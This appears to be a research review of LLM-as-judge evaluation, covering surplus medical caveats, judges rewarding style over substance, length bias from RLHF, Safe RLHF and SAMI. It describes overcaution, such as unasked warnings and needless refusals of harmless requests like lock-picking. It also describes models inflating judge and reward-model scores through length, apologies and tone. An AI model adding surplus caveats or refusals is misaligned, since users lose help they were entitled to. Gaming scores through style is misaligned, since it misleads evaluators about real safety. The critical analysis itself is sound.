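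Some researchers want more disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) examines model outputs from 2022 to 2025 and treats the decline in medical disclaimers as a safety problem. It argues that models often make mistakes, so users need a reminder that no professional has checked the answer. That is a fair point about users who don't already know this, but a reminder on every answer doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt. A permanent notice on the screen would serve the same purpose without lengthening each reply.

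### Warranted and surplus caveats

A caveat is warranted if it could change what someone asking the question should do. It usually names a circumstance the reader might be in and an action to take, as the paracetamol caveat does for people with liver or kidney conditions. A caveat is surplus if it would fit almost any answer or repeats a warning already given. For example, "This is not medical advice" applies equally to the vaccine and overdose questions, and gives neither reader anything to do.

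The distinction depends on the question, so a list of approved phrases can't define it. "Go to hospital now" is the best part of a reply to someone who has taken fourteen tablets, but it is bad advice for someone who has taken two and feels well. HealthBench deals with this by having physicians write separate criteria for each conversation, so the judge only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply advises urgent care. MIRA's general rules need less work from physicians, but the judge has to decide whether a caveat is clinically appropriate or there to avoid liability. That may be hard, since the judges Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether ordinary advice contained a warning at all.

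Physicians can't foresee everything, however. A sensible warning that none of them listed earns no points on HealthBench and, after adjustment, lowers the score by a few tenths of a point. Many surplus warnings have an equally small effect.

Negative criteria could close much of this gap if physicians wrote conversations in pairs. The overdose question would give 10 points for advising urgent care, and a matching question from someone who had taken two tablets would deduct 10 for the same advice. A model that sent everyone to hospital would gain nothing overall, so it would have to tell the two cases apart to keep its points.

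## Preference training that pleased the judge more than it improved safety tests

HealthBench gives the judge criteria for each reply. Most general benchmarks let the judge decide how to weigh accuracy, safety and presentation, so a model can gain points for qualities its developers weren't trying to improve. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference) tested whether models with higher judge scores also did better on tests with known answers. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, which was small even in 2024 and is far behind current models, so this is a historical case.

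### How Arena-Hard-Auto works

The benchmark was Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compared each of the tested model's answers with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The standard judge was the same GPT-4 Turbo model that AlpacaEval used. The judge first wrote its own answer to the question, then gave one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". It saw every pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model.

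The scoring counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one win, then fits a Bradley-Terry model. The final score is the tested model's estimated chance of beating GPT-4-0314, as a percentage.

Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes, but only at 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. Both figures are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that the judge's preferences were closer to voters' opinions than to test results.

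### Five criteria and one verdict

In their first experiment, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the prompt so that the judge had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, in that order, before giving its overall verdict. They then calculated how closely each criterion's scores followed the overall scores, and averaged the results across four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

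| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style and completeness much more weight than the other criteria, without being instructed to. The correlations don't establish this. They compare whole models, from a very weak one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and a model that is much better in one respect is usually better in most others. Even a judge that scored only correctness would therefore produce a high correlation for style.

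The lower correlation for safety is especially hard to interpret because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores. This is probably because the questions lean towards programming and other technical subjects, which give a model little opportunity to be dangerous. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that the judges would overlook a dangerous answer.

Each judge also gave all its scores in one reply, so one score could influence the next. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) shows this effect in the scoring of summaries. When the researchers moved coherence to a different place in the list of qualities, the earlier scores affected the coherence score. In Feuer and colleagues' prompt, style came last, immediately before the overall verdict, which could have made the style score and the verdict more alike.

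Conversely, a general impression of the answer may have determined the style score, which researchers who study human examiners call a halo effect. There is a hint of this in the results. The prompt defined good style as varied and conversational, and warned against long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The top-scoring fine-tuned model was Magpie with preference training. In a published sample, its answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", works through five headed sections made up mostly of lists, and closes with a summary and "Good luck!". Since style scores followed overall scores almost perfectly, this model must have scored very well on style, despite writing in the way the prompt discouraged.

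Asking about each criterion separately reduces the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had model judges score school essays on five skills. When six inexpensive judges received a separate request for each skill, the leftover correlation between scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the halo effect is stronger in models than in trained human examiners. Some recent studies, such as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), use separate requests in their main tests to reduce the halo effect.

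Feuer and colleagues also analysed 12,000 sets of scores that GPT-4o gave in individual comparisons. Scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. The results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between style and correctness, which makes it very hard to tell which of them determined the verdict. Safety scores were almost unrelated to the others, with an implied correlation of about 0.14 with style.

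A follow-up paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the averaging matters. For single comparisons, a weighted sum of all five criteria explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, so no single criterion can have correlated with those verdicts above about 0.84 (√0.70). For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the five criteria explained 10% or less. But once the verdicts were turned into a ranking of models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. A correlation of 0.999 between models' average scores is therefore compatible with a much weaker correlation in individual verdicts.

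Feuer, Tseng and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time, but did not do this for safety. The scores changed a lot, but the order of the models stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to give a usable safety verdict in 33% of comparisons, often writing "N/A", which again suggests that the questions seldom raised safety issues.

The result for conciseness is more convincing than the one for style. The prompt listed conciseness as a criterion and told the judges not to favour longer answers, yet a model's conciseness score was almost unrelated to its overall score. This fits other researchers' finding that judges of the same period preferred longer, more detailed answers.

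### Altering a whole set of answers

The second experiment avoids the problem of overlapping scores by changing the answers. Feuer and colleagues took all the top-scoring model's answers, altered them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The loss is a percentage of the original score, so a 63% loss from a score of 50 would leave 18.5.

| Alteration | Loss |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
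| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, rude tone | 96% |

The alterations were not equally severe, so the judge's penalties of 13% for a factual error and 96% for sarcasm are weaker evidence of wrong priorities than they seem. For the factual error, the researchers changed a single statement in each answer. In their example, they changed one bullet point in an answer several hundred words long, so that it advised formatting some extracted data inconsistently rather than consistently. The sarcasm affected nearly every line, and its instructions included "Try to annoy the reader". Most users would probably reject such an answer too. A fairer comparison would vary the number of errors to find out how many lower the score as much as a rude tone does.

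The judge may also have missed the errors, in which case it would need better knowledge or a reference answer. If it detected them but gave them little weight, it would need different instructions. The size of the loss doesn't show which happened.

The shortened answers lost useful content as well as surplus words. GPT-4o mini had instructions to remove "helpful tips and commentary" and all comments from computer code. In the published example, the short version still names two tools for reading PDF files but omits the explanation of what each is for. Some of the 63% loss may therefore be deserved, especially as people also marked down concise answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

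The same judge did not reward all added length. In a separate test on another model, Feuer and colleagues added real references that fit the general subject but not always the answer. This cut the score by 49%, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. None of the study's changes added hedges, caveats or apologies.

### Before and after preference training

The most important part of the work compares the judge's scores with results on SOS-Bench, a set of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. They cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and contain about 152,000 test items in total.

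Feuer and colleagues started with three models trained to imitate example answers from the Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat datasets, and compared each with a version further trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The pairs of preferred and rejected answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. This gave the DPO versions an advantage with a GPT-4 judge, because they had already been trained towards answers that a related model rated highly.

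| Model | Judge's score | Safety | Instruction following | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 25.5 |
| Tulu with DPO | 12.4 | 51.0 | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 43.9 | 36.6 | 23.6 |
| Magpie with DPO | 40.8 | 48.9 | 38.5 | 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 47.9 | 41.4 | 23.2 |
| UltraChat with DPO | 13.8 | 48.5 | 39.4 | 21.4 |

After DPO, all three models did better with the judge, but their world knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, more than sampling error can easily explain. Instruction following rose slightly in two models and fell in the third, but all three changes were well within the margin of error.

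Magpie gained 22.8 points with the judge and 5.0 on safety, but the ratio between these gains means little because the first score is a chance of beating GPT-4-0314 and the second is a percentage of correct answers. Comparing the models with one another is more useful. Tulu and Magpie both gained about 1.15 in Bradley-Terry strength from DPO, so they improved about equally by the judge's scores. Yet Magpie's safety score rose by 5.0 points and Tulu's by 0.4, a difference that the judge's scores alone would not have revealed.

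The judge's scores were also a poor guide to which model was safest. The judge scored Magpie with DPO far above the other models and Tulu before DPO lowest, yet Tulu before DPO was the safer of the two on these tests. Across all six models, the correlation between the judge's score and the safety score was about −0.2. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a strong positive one.

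A second comparison, using UltraChat and five methods of preference training, provides further evidence.

| Method | Judge's score | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 47.9 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 47.4 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 48.5 |

All five methods raised the judge's score, but four lowered safety. These results are somewhat uncertain because the two comparisons give different scores for the same models. UltraChat without preference training has a judge's score of 9.2 in one and 4.4 in the other. With DPO, its safety score is 48.5 in one and 46.8 in the other, so safety either rose by 0.6 points or fell by 1.1. The 48.5 is also IPO's score, which suggests a copying mistake, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

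### Why weak tracking doesn't mean no safety gain

Magpie's safety score rose by 5.0 points, far more than the 0.3-point margin of error on each score. In all three pairs of the main comparison, the model with the higher judge score also scored at least slightly higher on safety. The results show that the judge's score was a poor measure of safety, because similar increases in it came with very different changes in safety, but they don't show that preference training changed only the models' style.

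This also wasn't a test of safety training, since UltraFeedback is a general collection of rated answers and Arena-Hard's judge normally has no instruction to consider safety. Methods such as Safe RLHF, which uses separate human ratings of harmlessness, could have a stronger effect on safety test scores.

The safety score also covers much more than dangerous answers. Its small margin of error is consistent with pooling all of the roughly 129,000 safety items, in which case the largest tests would dominate the score. About 45% of the items come from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. An 11-point improvement on BBQ alone could account for Magpie's whole gain. StrongREJECT, which tests responses to forbidden requests, has only 310 items, so raising a model's score on it from 50% to 100% would add just 0.1 points to the combined score.

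WMDP, one of the tests in SOS-Bench, measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and SOS-Bench counts wrong answers to it as safe. A model that loses knowledge in general can therefore appear slightly safer. WMDP makes up less than 3% of the safety items, so this can't explain much of Magpie's gain, but it shows why results for each test would be more informative than the total.

### Newer judges

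According to *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such benchmarks, the newer version of Arena-Hard, 2.0, has 750 prompts, and its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge, with style control. A model like Magpie would therefore probably gain less from long, heavily formatted answers, although style control would not remove an advantage from its cheerful tone.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested whether instructions to put accuracy first would change the result. GPT-4.1 judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the same 500 questions, first with the standard instructions and then with instructions to prefer the more accurate answer even if the other was more helpful. The overall score changed by only half a point. The outcome changed on 26.9% of the questions, but repeating the test with the standard instructions changed it on 21.2%.

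This could mean that GPT-4.1 already weighted accuracy heavily, or that it often failed to identify the more accurate answer. With only two models, the changes may also have cancelled out. Yorke's result shows that a stable overall score is poor evidence about individual verdicts, which matters if developers use those verdicts to label training data or flag unsafe answers.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from substance more cleanly by varying them independently. It tests reward models on correct and incorrect answers, each written in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model chose the correct one only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark's safety questions include both harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless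 ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, so a judge can't do well on both by always preferring refusals.

Qu and colleagues came closest to repeating the DPO comparison with a newer judge. When they rescored models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1, every preference-trained model scored below the model it was trained from. They used different models from the DPO comparison and did not compare the scores with safety tests. But their result suggests that gains like Magpie's depended partly on the preferences of one GPT-4 judge, and that a developer who relied on that judge could have mistaken a change it favoured for general progress.

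## When safety training seems to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness

Arena-Hard gives each model one overall score. Developers who train a model for safety usually report separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each score may rise because of a different change in style.

### How a false joint gain arises

Suppose a judge compares a safety-trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. For each pair it decides which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. In the logistic model, the chances that it prefers the trained model are

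P(more helpful) = logistic(q_H + a_H·L + b_H·C + c_H·U)

P(more harmless) = logistic(q_S + a_S·L + b_S·C + c_S·U)

Here q_H and q_S are the true changes in helpfulness and harmlessness. L is the length that training added without adding content, C is the surplus caveats and apologies, and U is the extra hedges. The coefficients a, b and c are positive if the judge rewards the feature and negative if it penalises it. Each question has its own coefficients, because a judge might reward length when asked about helpfulness and ignore it when asked about safety.

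In a hypothetical example, training makes a model slightly less helpful and no safer, but its answers get longer and more of them contain an apology or a stock warning.

| Part of the score | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.2 | 0 |
| Effect of extra length | +0.6 | 0 |
| Effect of extra apologies and caveats | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Reported win rate | 60% | 62% |
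| Win rate without the effects of style | 45% | 50% |

The developer would report that the model had improved in both helpfulness and harmlessness when it had got worse. Controlling for length would correct only the helpfulness figure, lowering it to 45% and leaving the harmlessness figure at 62%. The training would then seem to have made the model much safer and slightly less helpful.

The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. GPT-4-class judges often favoured longer answers in general comparisons. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons, added length didn't help, but an apology gave an answer an advantage of about 0.6 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. That figure comes from putting an apology on every answer, so training that adds apologies to a tenth of answers would have a much smaller effect. The effect of caveats on safety verdicts is unknown.

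Some of the 0.5 might also be deserved. If half of it came from warnings that readers needed, the model did become safer, and the fair win rate for harmlessness would be 56%.

Hedges have the opposite effect because most judges mark them down. If the trained model also wrote "I'm not sure" more often, and this lowered its helpfulness score by 0.3, its win rate would fall from 60% to about 52%. A penalty of 0.4 would cancel the apparent gain.

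### How training lengthens answers

The example assumes that training makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict preferences, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers trained small Llama models on three sets of helpfulness data. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

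They also tried two shortcuts. One replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The other involved no training and kept the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model. The table gives average lengths in tokens and win rates against the starting model.

| Data | Starting model | Standard training | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
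|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 | 230, 58% | 118, 56% | 141, 48% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 203 | 257, 58% | 252, 59% | 249, 57% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 59 | 94, 63% | 98, 64% | 117, 52% |

Standard training made answers 27% to 130% longer. Training with a reward based only on length produced about the same win rates with the judges, so the win rates couldn't show whether the chatbot had learned anything from the reward model besides writing longer answers.

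Length alone does not explain the judges' choices. On the general questions and the conversations, the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from length-only training, but it won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that length-only training did better because it penalized drifting too far from the starting model. Repetitive padding would incur a large penalty, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. That fits Hu and colleagues' view that judges reward the information in longer answers.

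The reward models strongly tended to score longer answers higher. Across answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. The preferred answer was the longer one in only 56 to 63% of the training pairs, so the reward models had greatly amplified a mild tendency in the data.

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each bin to see how much of the improvement in reward came from length. Improvement within bins accounted for 2% of the total gain on the general questions, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions. The rest came from moving to longer answers. These shares describe the reward model's scores, so they don't measure how much of the judges' preference was due to length.

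A reward model for harmlessness, by contrast, tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), and training on it alone didn't lengthen answers. Singhal and colleagues note that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often harmless. When safety training uses both helpfulness and harmlessness feedback, the pressure towards longer answers therefore probably comes from the helpfulness feedback.

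Training can also improve answers without lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical data so that longer answers no longer won more often. The model trained on that data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and its answers beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On the conversations, the same method beat standard training only 44% of the time.

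### Safe RLHF

One of the best-known gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Llama, in three rounds to produce Beaver-v3. In each round, paid workers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, C, which scores harmful answers above zero.

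The training then tries to

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C staying below a limit

It does this by maximising R − λC, where the weight λ changes during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the answers are safe enough, λ falls and training can focus more on helpfulness. The limit was zero in the first round and a stricter −3 in the other two.

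The table shows how many Elo points Beaver-v3 gained over Alpaca-7B, with the win rate that each difference implies.

| Quality | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +245 (80%) | +364 (89%) |
| Harmlessness | +268 (82%) | +238 (80%) |

The human ratings make it unlikely that the joint gain came mainly from a stylistic preference specific to GPT-4. Such a preference should have made the gains larger in GPT-4's ratings than in the human ones. GPT-4's helpfulness gain was instead 119 points smaller, and its harmlessness gain was only 30 points larger, which is about 0.17 out of a total gain of 1.54 in log-odds.

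GPT-4 and the raters may still have shared a preference, most obviously for longer answers, which people tend to favour too. Dai and colleagues don't report how long the answers were, but Beaver-v3's were probably longer than Alpaca's, because Singhal and colleagues found that similar training lengthened the answers of similar models. The raters may also have come from the team that labelled the training data, in which case Beaver-v3 had already been trained on their preferences.

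For harmlessness there is better evidence. Workers also labelled individual answers as safe or harmful, and the harmful share fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. An answer gets no credit on this measure for being longer or politer than a rival. Suppose that a safe answer always beats a harmful one, and that pairs with the same label split evenly. Beaver-v3's win rate should then be

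0.5 + (0.5308 − 0.0245) / 2 = 75%

That is equivalent to about 194 Elo points, which is most of the gain that both GPT-4 and the human raters reported. The rest could come from style or from safety differences that a yes-or-no label misses. So most of the harmlessness gain was probably real, though the starting model gave harmful answers more than half the time.

Apologies could have fooled workers too, but Dai and colleagues knew about this problem. When they asked an earlier version, Beaver-v1, about the ideal murder weapon, it declined at the beginning and end of its answer but discussed knives and guns in between. They classed such answers as partially harmful and, in later rounds, added prompts that exposed this kind of failure. Beaver-v3 refused the same question in about 130 words, including advice to contact the police, a mental health professional or a crisis centre.

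The helpfulness gain is harder to interpret. Many of the test prompts came from the 14 categories of harm or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and the published examples suggest that Beaver-v3 refuses many of these. In the researchers' illustration, an answer that explains how to become a serial killer counts as more helpful than a refusal, so more refusals should have lowered the helpfulness score. Perhaps Beaver-v3's other answers were so much better than Alpaca's that they made up for it, or perhaps raters judged long, courteous refusals to be somewhat helpful. The paper doesn't give separate results for ordinary questions, which would show which explanation is right.

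GPT-4's instructions also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Both prompts included an instruction to disregard length. The harmlessness prompt listed the 14 kinds of harm and added that an answer that was already safe should try to provide more helpful information. GPT-4 was therefore supposed to rate the more informative of two safe answers as more harmless. Even an unbiased judge would then count some of the gain in helpfulness a second time, as harmlessness.

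GPT-4's verdicts nevertheless distinguished helpfulness from harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. At both extremes, GPT-4's verdicts showed that one quality improved while the other got worse. If one change of style had been enough to raise both scores, the choice of weight should have mattered much less.

### Training on helpfulness alone

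A more recent experiment produced gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness without any safety training. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) mostly study simulated robots and cars in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, but they include a preliminary test on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They trained it on the Safe RLHF data in several ways and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained version with the starting model. The cost column gives the average score from a cost model, where lower is safer.

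| Training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

Li and colleagues attribute the 60.7% to what they call semantic coupling. They argue that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in text, whereas a robot's speed and safety conflict because a faster robot collides more often. This is plausible for many requests. For example, a clear and accurate answer about medicine is both more helpful and less dangerous than a muddled one.

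Training for helpfulness may instead have changed the style of the answers, and Gemini may have rewarded that style on both questions. Li and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so readers can't check whether the answers got longer. Length alone probably doesn't explain the result, since it had little effect on safety verdicts in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, but a more polished or polite manner could have had an effect.

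The judge's instructions may matter too. The experiment used Dai and colleagues' code. If it also used their harmlessness prompt, Gemini was instructed to give safe answers extra credit for helpful information, so a more helpful model would win on harmlessness without being any safer.

An average cost of −0.57 is on the safe side of the threshold, but without a figure for the starting model, it is unclear whether the cost fell. Helpfulness and harmlessness also don't always improve together, since in *Safe RLHF* putting nearly all the weight on helpfulness reduced harmlessness. Counting harmful answers before and after training on helpfulness would directly test whether the two are linked.

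The result is a useful baseline whatever its cause. A 60.7% win rate corresponds to 0.43 in the logistic model, compared with 1.18 for Safe RLHF's 76.5%. If the same cause affected both models, it accounts for about a third of Safe RLHF's measured gain in harmlessness, and the safety data account for the rest.

### A joint gain that survived length correction

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) reports gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness, and corrects both for length. Its method, SAMI, needs no ratings of answers. Another language model, Claude Opus, writes principles for an assistant, such as being helpful and harmless, together with their opposites. The model in training then answers each question under different sets of principles. Training makes each answer more probable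 under the principles that produced it and less probable under the others, so the model's behaviour depends more on the principles it is given.

Answers grew longer as training went on. Fränken and colleagues had expected this, because the calculation implicitly rewards longer text, as direct preference optimisation does. They also knew that GPT-4, their judge, tended to favour long answers, so they used a balanced win rate. This gives equal weight to the questions where the trained model's answer is longer and those where it isn't. Dubois and colleagues later compared this length-balancing method with their regression.

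Suppose that 80% of a trained model's answers are longer than the starting model's and win 65% of the time, while the other 20% are the same length or shorter and win 45% of the time. The raw win rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61%. The balanced rate is the simple average of 65% and 45%, or 55%. If the share of longer answers rose to 95% and the win rate in each group stayed the same, the raw rate would rise to 64% but the balanced rate would still be 55%.

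Fränken and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B on 250 ordinary requests for help and 250 requests meant to provoke harmful answers, both from Bai and colleagues' data. After three rounds of training, its win rate against the starting model, corrected for answer length, was 66% on the requests for help and 77% on the harmful ones. The uncorrected rates, which the paper shows only in a chart, were higher in the later rounds. Length had therefore inflated both scores, but the model still improved on both kinds of request after the correction.

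For both figures, however, GPT-4 decided which answer better followed a set of principles that included helpfulness and harmlessness, so neither figure measures one quality alone. A helpful manner could partly explain a high score on harmful requests, and caution could partly explain a high score on ordinary ones. The figures show a joint gain across two kinds of request, which is slightly different from the joint gain in *Safe RLHF*.

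The model's lead over Mistral's own instruction-tuned version was much smaller, at 54% and 57%. In the first rounds of that comparison, the correction raised the new model's score because the instruction-tuned model's answers were longer.

Balancing is a rough correction that works well if being longer helps an answer about as much as being shorter hurts it. In the example above, the 65% and 45% are consistent with a quality advantage of 0.2 and a length effect of 0.4 in either direction. The quality advantage alone would give a win rate of 55%. But if the longer answers are 200 words longer and the shorter ones only 10 words shorter, the two length effects don't cancel, and the balanced rate is still too high. The balanced rate can also be too low if the longer answers were better, and AlpacaEval's regression can over-correct in the same way.

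The balanced win rate is also noisier because one group is small. With 250 questions and the shares in the example, its standard error would be about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the raw rate. This matters little for win rates of 66% and 77%, but a balanced rate of 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

Nor does the correction deal with caveats. The paper's sample answers include both real improvements and changes of manner:

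- Asked how to pick a lock, the starting model gave instructions. The trained model said that lock-picking was illegal in most places, which is doubtful for a person's own lock, and recommended a locksmith.
- Asked for pranks with a pen, the starting model refused. The trained model suggested some harmless ones, although two of its five ideas were identical.
- Asked for the actor Ryan Reynolds's email address, both models declined and suggested other ways to reach him. The starting model took 43 words and the trained model 118, including a reminder to respect people's privacy.
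- Asked about wild dogs, both models mistakenly described only dingoes, at similar length. The trained model added that people shouldn't keep them as pets.

The answer about pranks is more helpful, and the one about locks is at least more cautious. The longer refusal is hardly safer than the shorter one, but a judge might prefer it. Nobody asked for the warning about dogs, and it is too short for a length correction to remove any credit a judge gives it.

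SAMI could also raise win rates without making answers longer. Fränken and colleagues used it to train models to write short but comprehensive summaries. With principles from Claude Opus, the summaries became shorter over the three rounds, and Mistral 7B's summaries still beat the starting model's 70% of the time. The instructions for GPT-4, the judge, favoured concise summaries, so the test doesn't show what happens when a judge is free to reward length.

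### Checks on a reported joint gain

Researchers still report joint gains from raw win rates. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF. After training, they estimate the model's average cost on new prompts and accept the model only if even a pessimistic estimate is below the limit:

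average cost + t × s / √m ≤ limit

Here m is the number of prompts, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on how much certainty the developer wants. With their setting, the chance of accepting a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%, and this never happened in 30 trials.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model, though. If the cost model treats apologies as a sign of safety, a model that apologises a lot can pass the test. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained Llama model to its starting point 87% of the time for helpfulness and 85% for harmlessness. Style alone is unlikely to explain gains that large, but the win rates alone can't show how much it contributed.

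The table compares results from the four papers. The win rates are against each starting model, with helpfulness first. Fränken and colleagues' figures are instead for requests for help and harmful requests.

| Study | Win rates | Answer lengths | Length correction | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 80%, 82% (implied by Elo) | Not given | None | Yes, with safety labels |
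| Fränken and colleagues | 66%, 77% | Plotted for each round | Balanced win rate | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues | 87%, 85% | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
| Li and colleagues | 81%, 82% | Not given | None | None |

Answer lengths are easy to report, but a single average can mislead because refusals are short. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words before training. After training, it refuses 30% of requests in 40 words each and answers the rest in 270. The average is still about 200, although the answers that aren't refusals are 35% longer. Readers need separate averages for refusals and answers, and for harmless and dangerous requests.

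Counts of refusals and caveats should have the same breakdown. A fall in harmful answers from 53% to 2% is much less impressive if the model also refuses half of the harmless questions. For caveats, the useful figure is how many appear in answers to questions that didn't call for any, like the one about wild dogs.

Developers should report length-matched or length-corrected helpfulness and harmlessness scores next to the raw ones, because the difference suggests how much of each gain came from length.

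Altered copies of answers, like those in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tie test, can show the effect of apologies and other features. If the developer gives the starting model's answers the trained model's typical openings, warnings or length, the same judge's verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness directly measure the style effects in the two equations. Two hundred pairs are enough to detect an effect as large as the 62% in the example, since they give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The features need to be tested separately as well as together, because a penalty for hedges could otherwise hide a reward for apologies.

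Human ratings are most useful if the raters don't know which model wrote which answer and didn't label the training data. It also helps to ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In Dai and colleagues' study, workers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Because people like long answers too, some of the comparisons should be between answers of similar length.

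The last check is a safety test that doesn't depend on anyone's preference between two answers, such as a count of the dangerous requests the model fulfils. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, similar gains in judge scores came with very different changes in safety scores. The safety test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in RM-Bench. Helpfulness needs an equivalent test, such as questions with known answers. A model that improves on both kinds of test has become both more helpful and more harmless, regardless of how its style affected the judge's scores.
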